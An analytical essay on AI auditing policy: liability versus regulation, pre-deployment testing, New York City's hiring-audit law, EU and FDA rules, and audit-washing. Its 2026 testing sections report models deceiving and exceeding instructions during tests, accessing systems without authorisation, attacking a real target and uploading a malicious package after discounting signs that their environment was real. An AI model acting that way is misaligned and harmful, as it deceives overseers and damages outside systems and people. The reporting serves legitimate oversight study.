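To check for unreported harms, auditors could take a random sample of several thousand people affected by a system, find out what happened to each, and count how many of the harms were already in the agency's complaints and incident files. If most were there, regulators could rely on incident reports combined with a count of uses. If only one in ten was there, the agency could not cite a lack of complaints as evidence that its system was safe.

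## Whether some harms must be caught before deployment

Good records can help a regulator stop a harmful system and compensate the people it has already hurt. But this works only if the company responsible can pay, the victims can show what harmed them, and the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to step in. If any of these conditions fails, there is a case for even imperfect checks before launch.

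### When paying afterwards is not enough

A government can make companies pay for the harm they cause (liability) or make them follow safety rules beforehand (regulation). Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine which works better: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether companies could pay in full for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each approach costs to run. A required pre-deployment audit is a form of regulation. An outcome audit can provide evidence for a liability claim or lead the owner to withdraw the system.

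Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the argument in mathematical form. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm the accident would do. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. But a company with assets y, whose victims will sue with probability q, minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

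The company takes enough care only if it is certain to be sued and can pay for all the harm. In the invented benefits example, switching every office to the new model would have caused about 2,600 more people to lose benefits in the first year. The table compares the vendor, assuming each of those people loses $3,000, with the developer of a language model that could help someone build a biological weapon. All the figures are invented.

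| | Benefits model | Model that could help build a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, h | $7.8 million | $1 trillion |
| Company's assets, y | $20 million | $50 billion |
| Chance of a successful claim, q | 10% | 50% |
| What the company expects to pay if the harm occurs | $780,000 | $25 billion |
| Share of the harm | 10% | 2.5% |

A pilot that cost $1 million and prevented all $7.8 million of harm to claimants would be well worth its price, but the vendor would save only $780,000 by running it if a tenth of the victims claimed damages. The others may not claim, perhaps because they don't know that a model flagged them. *liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives the standard remedy of dividing the damages by q, which is one-tenth here. Each victim who claimed would receive ten times their loss, and the vendor would expect to pay the full $7.8 million. An outcome audit can have a similar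 effect by finding the victims. If it enabled 90% of them to claim, the vendor would expect to pay about $7 million and would have good reason to run the pilot.

Neither remedy works for the weapon, because the company could pay only 5% of the harm even if victims were certain to win, and raising the damages wouldn't give it more money. A safeguard that cut the chance of disaster by one in a thousand would be worth $1 billion to society but only $25 million to the company. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell lists safety regulation among the responses, along with criminal liability and minimum asset requirements for companies.

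The two cases also differ in timing, which Shavell's model leaves out. If monitoring exposes the benefits model's fault after two months, the county can repay the roughly 400 people harmed by then. With a weapon, the first clear evidence may be an attack, and because attacks are so rare, a long record without one is weak evidence of safety.

The case for regulation is weaker where the regulator knows less than the companies do. In Shavell's model, a regulator who can't tell how much harm each company might do sets one standard to suit the average. Low-risk companies then spend too much on care and high-risk ones too little. Requiring the same trial for every welfare model could be too strict for an office that uses one to sort its post, and still too lax for an office that uses one to stop people's payments. With weapons, governments may know about dangers that developers underestimate, and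 Shavell shows that regulation can correct for such mistakes.

Combining regulation with liability is often best. The required standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of paying damages pushes the riskier companies to do more. But if companies expect to bear very little of the harm, liability adds nothing, and only regulation can make them take precautions. The benefits model therefore needs a modest test before launch and an audit of outcomes afterwards. For the weapon, preventing harm depends almost entirely on precautions taken in advance.

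All this assumes that the required precaution reduces the risk. If a test misses the danger, the company has spent money without making anyone safer. Shavell's conditions can identify harms that it would be a mistake to wait for, but they can't show that a pre-deployment audit would catch them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

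### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe by examining it without knowing where and how people will use it. Their essay is mainly about misuse.

Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for an email telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached. The danger is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so the model could reliably refuse such requests only by refusing to write ordinary work emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They argue similarly that most questions a would-be biological attacker would ask are about biology in general, and that the hard part is the physical work, such as getting materials and growing cells without killing them.

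They still think testing models is useful, because it can give early warning of what attackers can do with the best models, so that others can prepare defences. They want outsiders to lead this testing because a developer has a reason not to find out how powerful an attack it could build. If it did, it might have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous product.

O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some precautions make sense in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it. O'Keefe adds that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements ruling out either kind are unhelpful.

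The two sides partly address different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a tester can declare a model safe without knowing how it will be used, and they are right that a tester can't do this for phishing emails. O'Keefe asks where to put a precaution, and it can be worth putting one in the model even if the model can't distinguish good requests from bad. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this in a footnote about nude images. A model can't determine whether the person depicted has consented, but they consider a ban on all such images a worthwhile trade-off because users would lose much less than they would from a ban on emails.

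Two invented examples show that the trade-off can go either way. In the first, 100 out of 100,000 requests for emails are for phishing, and each of those does $1,000 of harm. Refusing every request would prevent $100,000 of harm, but if each honest email is worth $5, it would cost honest users about $500,000. In the second, one out of 100,000 requests for help with a risky step in virology comes from an attacker, and the expected harm is $10 million. If each honest answer is worth $50, refusing every request would cost honest users about $5 million and prevent an expected $10 million of harm.

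This calculation should count only the harm an attacker could do with the model beyond what textbooks, search engines and other models already allow. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the marginal risk. If the attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere, the model's refusal would prevent almost no harm.

Safety engineers have long judged products in context. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe that the same humanoid robot needs different precautions in a care home, where it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, and in a factory, where the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff. A car industry standard allows engineers to assess a part separately from any particular vehicle. But when one of the three advised on an electric motor that could be fitted to one wheel, every wheel or an axle, covering every arrangement proved harder than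 analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

However, McDermid and colleagues compare dangerous abilities in AI models, such as automating cyberattacks, to what aircraft engineers call "particular risks". Their example is an engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines. The comparison supports O'Keefe's side because engine makers have to test for broken blades whatever route the aircraft will fly. It makes sense to look for a failure before knowing the setting if it would be disastrous in many settings.

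The argument from context is also weaker for AI agents than for the chatbots of 2024. A chatbot that writes a phishing email has no information about the attachment. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, however, Mythos 5 had evidence that its target was a real person and attacked anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much better, and since only the model had changed, the difference must have come from the model, even if suspicion of a test explains part of it.

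### What testing stopped in 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But it had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task.

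Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the delayed model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published a safety document for the models that followed, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section on deception.

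This supports the argument from leverage better than Gender Shades did, because OpenAI found the fault while it could still decide not to launch.

It is weaker evidence that the tests prevented harm, because nobody will learn what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public use. OpenAI may also have set a higher bar because of what its agents had already done. A week before the decision, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission.

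OpenAI also chose the threshold itself. Jackson credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. That seems right for any harm the company couldn't pay for because, by Shavell's reasoning, its own costs don't reliably indicate how careful it should be. A rival under more commercial pressure could also release a similar model.

More often, developers respond to a worrying test result by adding safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so in 2025 before releasing new models, because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

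OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, the model before the one it shelved. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety policy. *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September after more tests. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra later that month with stronger safeguards.

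This was the kind of early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for, and it came from a developer they would have expected to avoid finding out. The case shows that a company can overcome the incentive they describe, though one case doesn't remove that incentive.

### Harm during the tests

Tests required before deployment may themselves be unsafe. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where people could have downloaded it.

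Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, but judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

Both sides of the argument about model properties can cite these incidents. Proper isolation would have prevented the break-ins whichever model Anthropic was testing. A more careful model would have stopped when it saw signs that the systems were real, even with the faulty connection. There is reason to have both precautions, since either could have been enough.

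eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had an incident before release, when one of its models accessed outside systems during internal hacking tests. OpenAI then tightened the isolation of its research systems and paused its largest planned training run of one kind.

Testing before release is still worthwhile, because a company that skipped the tests would have sold models with the same tendencies to many more people. But some checks need to happen earlier. The configuration error in effect deployed the Claude models by accident, because it let them act on real systems. An auditor should confirm that the test environment is sealed before giving a model hacking tasks, and monitor the network while the test runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows a similar order, starting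 with containment during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and then protection against misuse when the public does.

### A dangerous outcome studied safely

Nobody can run a trial to see whether a model leads to more biological attacks. But researchers can study a step toward one, such as whether AI helps beginners do the necessary laboratory work. This gives better evidence than a test of the model's knowledge, and it doesn't require anyone to make a weapon.

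In one such trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either mid-2025 language models or only the internet. The tasks stood in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks.

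The trial therefore found no significant difference, but so few people succeeded that it could have missed a large one. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends to a rise of about 6 percentage points, which would nearly double the completion rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, one of the steps that Narayanan and Kapoor had called hard. There, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The results suggest that AI helped a little with parts of the work but didn't make many beginners competent at virology.

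The trial is still valuable because it measured what people did. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised an earlier OpenAI study for testing only whether a model helped people find information, when an attacker also needs a laboratory, equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, so they could test whether people could do the work, but not whether AI would help an attacker obtain what the work requires. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, or about teams with months to practise.

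The 2026 result also doesn't show what newer models would do. The models tested were already more than half a year old when the results came out in February 2026, and developers have since released much more capable ones. A newer model might explain a failed experiment better, or ask for a photograph of the cells and spot the mistake. A regulator who treated the result as clearance for later models would be relying on a test of a different model. But a newer model won't necessarily help novices more, because people can fail to use good advice, as they did with the medical chatbots.

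### Trials that would settle more

The obvious next step is to repeat the biology trial with three groups: one with no AI, one with the mid-2025 models and one with a current model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate, the trial would need about 320 people in each group, around four times as many as before. Developers would first publish forecasts of the result based on their usual written tests. If the forecasts were right for two or three generations of models, regulators could rely on the written tests and save laboratory trials for models with surprising scores. If the models helped participants much more than forecast, there would be a strong case for blocking the riskiest kinds of help by default until a trial showed they were safe.

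Researchers could check pre-deployment tests of AI agents by studying models that developers held back. They could run GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, and the models OpenAI released on the same long tasks in sealed copies of ordinary office networks. Reviewers who don't know which model is which would then count the unauthorised actions. If Astra did no worse than the released models, its poor test scores were a false alarm. If it did much worse, the tests had found a real danger, and other developers' models should have to pass them too.

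Independent testers could examine models that have broken into real systems, without being told what the models did and using only methods available before the incidents. If they found the dangerous behaviour in most of the models, a law could reasonably make such tests a condition of release. If they missed most of it, passing the tests would be weak grounds for release, and regulators would do better to limit which systems new agents can access.

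## What laws make auditors check, and with what effect

Several governments already require checks on AI systems, some before release and some while the systems are in use. The rules differ most in what happens after a bad result. Researchers know most about New York City's hiring law because it requires employers to publish their audits, which lets outsiders review them.

### New York's impact ratio

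New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

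The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York* define a group's selection rate as the share of its applicants who move forward, and its impact ratio as

selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool advances 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied and can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

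The impact ratio doesn't depend on whether the tool picks capable applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that half of each group could do. A tool that advances the 50 capable men and 50 capable women has an impact ratio of 1, and so does a tool that advances only the 100 people who couldn't do the job. The audit therefore doesn't examine accuracy or job performance. US civil rights law goes further. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under that law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

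For tools that give scores, the city's rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers can interview half of their applicants, so this comparison can differ greatly from the share of each group that gets an interview. If 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of them are men, it has selected 8% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

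### Few audits and little enforcement

Five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%), according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The paper doesn't call the other employers lawbreakers, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, and two of them could use the same model but only one would need an audit. A missing report may therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is breaking the law.

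Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. Publishing a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who might sue for discrimination, and such a case can cost much more than the fine for not publishing. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls about hiring tools that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the agency. DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

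The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and has a new commissioner, more staff and a new data analysis division. In its November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More inspections would probably produce more audits, but they wouldn't change what the audits measure.

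### What the published audits hid

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding in *Null Compliance* that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, because those ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If every ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 70% of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios also come from small groups, where a few decisions can change the result, so a single low ratio is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove discrimination.

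Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected k, and another x applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

k / (n + x) to (k + x) / (n + x).

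Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 / 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were women it selected, the ratio would be 1.27. In audits that gave the number of applicants with missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely because it assigns every unknown applicant to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

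Some audits had little connection to the tool's real use. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real cases, and auditors did so in 16% of the reports. One audit used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores, and another used test data in which every group was selected at the same rate.

Auditors may also pool real data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains none of its own decisions. Pooling can also hide discrimination. Suppose 60% of white and 30% of Black applicants advance for one job, the rates are reversed for another, and all four groups are the same size. Each job has a ratio of 0.5 for the less favoured group, but in the pooled data both races advance at 45%, so the ratio is 1.

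In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found this effect in records of about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened between 2018 and 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model compared their play with that of people already in the job. Overall, the model recommended 52.5% of applications from Black candidates and 58.3% of those from white candidates, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above 0.8. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to these positions. If the model had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

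To prevent this, the vendor had tried to remove bias from each model. In a study it funded, outside researchers had confirmed that seven models were built under a constraint against adverse impact. The vendor had more than 500 models, so those seven may still have worked as intended, but checking how developers had built a few models was a poor guide to outcomes across all the jobs.

The data also showed a harm that no audit of a single employer's tool could detect. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than chance would explain. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. But Bommasani and colleagues didn't test whether the games predict job performance, so their study can't show how many of the rejected people would have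 done the work well.

### How other rules divide the work

The table compares New York's law with four other sets of rules.

| Rules | Before use or release | While in use | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Bias audit | New audit every year | The employer must publish it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Conformity assessment | Monitoring and incident reports | The maker must fix or withdraw the system |
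| EU Digital Services Act, largest platforms | Risk assessment of major new features | Yearly risk assessment and independent audit | The platform must respond in writing, and regulators can fine it for violations |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), most AI devices | Comparison with a device already on sale | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | The FDA can refuse clearance or seek a recall |
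| US framework for top AI models | Voluntary government access | Not public | Not public |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring both kinds of check. Its high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, education, welfare, policing and courts. Before selling one, the provider must manage its risks, examine the training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The system must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act doesn't define with a number. The provider then confirms that the system meets these requirements through a conformity assessment. For most uses other than biometrics, this doesn't require an outside auditor.

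After the sale, the provider must collect data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and must normally report serious incidents within 15 days. This post-market monitoring checks whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, and doesn't require a comparison group. The benefits model that drove honest claimants away could therefore satisfy the monitoring rules, unless the monitoring plan covered abandoned claims. A public agency must also forecast the effects on people's rights before it first uses such a system.

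It is too early to say how well this works. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and require developers of the most powerful models to test them and report serious incidents.

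The Digital Services Act focuses on systems already in operation. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these services must assess how they contribute to risks such as illegal content, harm to children and interference in elections. They must then pay an independent firm to audit whether they have met their duties under the Act. If the auditor finds problems, the service has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it won't. The audit mainly covers compliance, so an auditor may check that a platform studied its effects on teenagers, but not whether teenagers are worse off.

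The FDA clears most AI devices by checking whether each is as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. For software that reads scans, the evidence is usually its accuracy on past images. This helps explain why few authorised devices have been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. In September 2025 the agency asked the public, without creating new duties, how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect a decline when patients or clinical practice change.

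The voluntary US framework of 2026 gives the government access to top models before release. Its text was still unpublished in September, so outsiders couldn't tell which results would lead officials to object or what a developer would have to do about them. Government testers may well find dangerous abilities early, but the public can't judge whether a model met a secret standard.

### Which audits change what companies do

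In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) compared audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. They reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and examples from the other groups, looking for consequences such as a changed product, a fine or a new law. Only some of the audits had led to the kind of accountability they sought.

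Journalists' audits had the most impact. Work by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a legal settlement that made Facebook stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements. It also helped end a system for allocating livers that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigning lawyers at Foxglove helped get the algorithm that had graded British school-leavers withdrawn. Academic audits often had no clear effect, though Gender Shades was an exception. The effects of consultancies' audits were also mostly unclear, partly because the firms publish so little.

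According to Birhane and colleagues, what auditors did with an audit mattered more than when it took place or whether insiders or outsiders carried it out. Effective auditors named a particular system, said what should change and took the result to people who could press for that change. Most academic papers reported only their measurements. Only 14% of the abstracts of papers auditing products, models or algorithms used the word "accountability".

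This evidence can't show what share of audits succeed. Birhane and colleagues chose ProPublica and The Markup because they were prominent, and they are prominent partly because their investigations had results. Companies also seldom publish internal audits, so a fault that staff fixed before launch wouldn't appear in this evidence. The finding about timing is therefore a weak argument against early audits, though it is better evidence that an audit needs someone to act on it.

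The hiring software company HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the scope itself. It later stopped using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Critics said HireVue had misrepresented the audit's findings.

TikTok gave in much faster when a regulator could suspend the feature in question. In April 2024 it launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess risks before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks the law covers. The European Commission said TikTok had not done this properly and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days and agreed in August to withdraw them from the EU permanently. Nobody had to prove that the rewards had made anyone addicted.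 The case supports the argument from leverage, although the regulator used its power just after launch instead of before.

### Audit-washing

A weak audit can do harm if people trust it. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance and let a company get credit for work it hasn't done. It cites a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google in several cases during the same period.

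Its main case, Facebook's civil rights audit, fits the label less well, because the auditors published a damning 89-page report in 2020 and so hardly gave false assurance. The problem was that nothing obliged Facebook to act on the report, and the company said it would not make every change the auditors called for.

New York offers clearer examples of the false legitimacy that critics of fairness audits warn about. One vendor wrote that its bias audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

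Companies have good reason to prefer audits that are easy to pass. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio in an afternoon from a table of applicants. To find out whether a tool picks good workers, the employer has to hire people, wait, and record how they perform, and may learn that the tool is useless. If the law requires only the ratio, a company that pays for the harder study takes on a risk that its competitors avoid.

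A company can also improve its published ratio by choosing among several sets of data. Suppose a tool's true ratio is 0.76, and random variation typically moves the measured ratio by about 0.05 either way. A single audit would have roughly a 20% chance of showing 0.8 or more. If the company can choose the best result from five independent sets of data, the chance rises to about 70%. The auditor doesn't have to falsify anything, and a reader who sees only the published audit can't detect the selection.

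### What a weak duty can build

Defenders of weak laws reply that these laws create records and a profession that later laws can build on. *Null Compliance* acknowledges that Local Law 144 created work for auditors and made more information public. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing firms. The German Marshall Fund hopes that once the industry agrees on common standards, algorithm audits will change technology as financial audits changed business in the twentieth century.

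The argument is convincing about records. Researchers discovered the random scores and the missing applicants because employers had to publish something, and the comptroller could repeat DCWP's checks and show that they were poor. But some employers or auditors erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address, so Gerchick and colleagues had to save their own copies. They want the enforcing agency to keep every audit in a public archive and in a standard format, which would cost little. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring the impact ratio for each position, which would also be cheap for a vendor that already has the data.

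The auditing profession may not improve by itself. The city bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but the employer still chooses the auditor, so a strict firm could lose business. More audits of this kind would give auditors practice at calculating ratios but little practice at testing whether a tool works.

The city could change that by requiring employers to interview some applicants chosen at random, without showing the interviewers their scores. An employer with 2,400 applicants for a position, about the average in the pymetrics data, would interview 40 of them this way. Over 20 positions, that would be 800 interviews, enough to show whether interviewers rate the people a tool rejects lower than the people it recommends. Interviews are an imperfect guide to job performance, but employers would hire some of the rejected applicants and could then compare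 their work with that of the people the tool had recommended.
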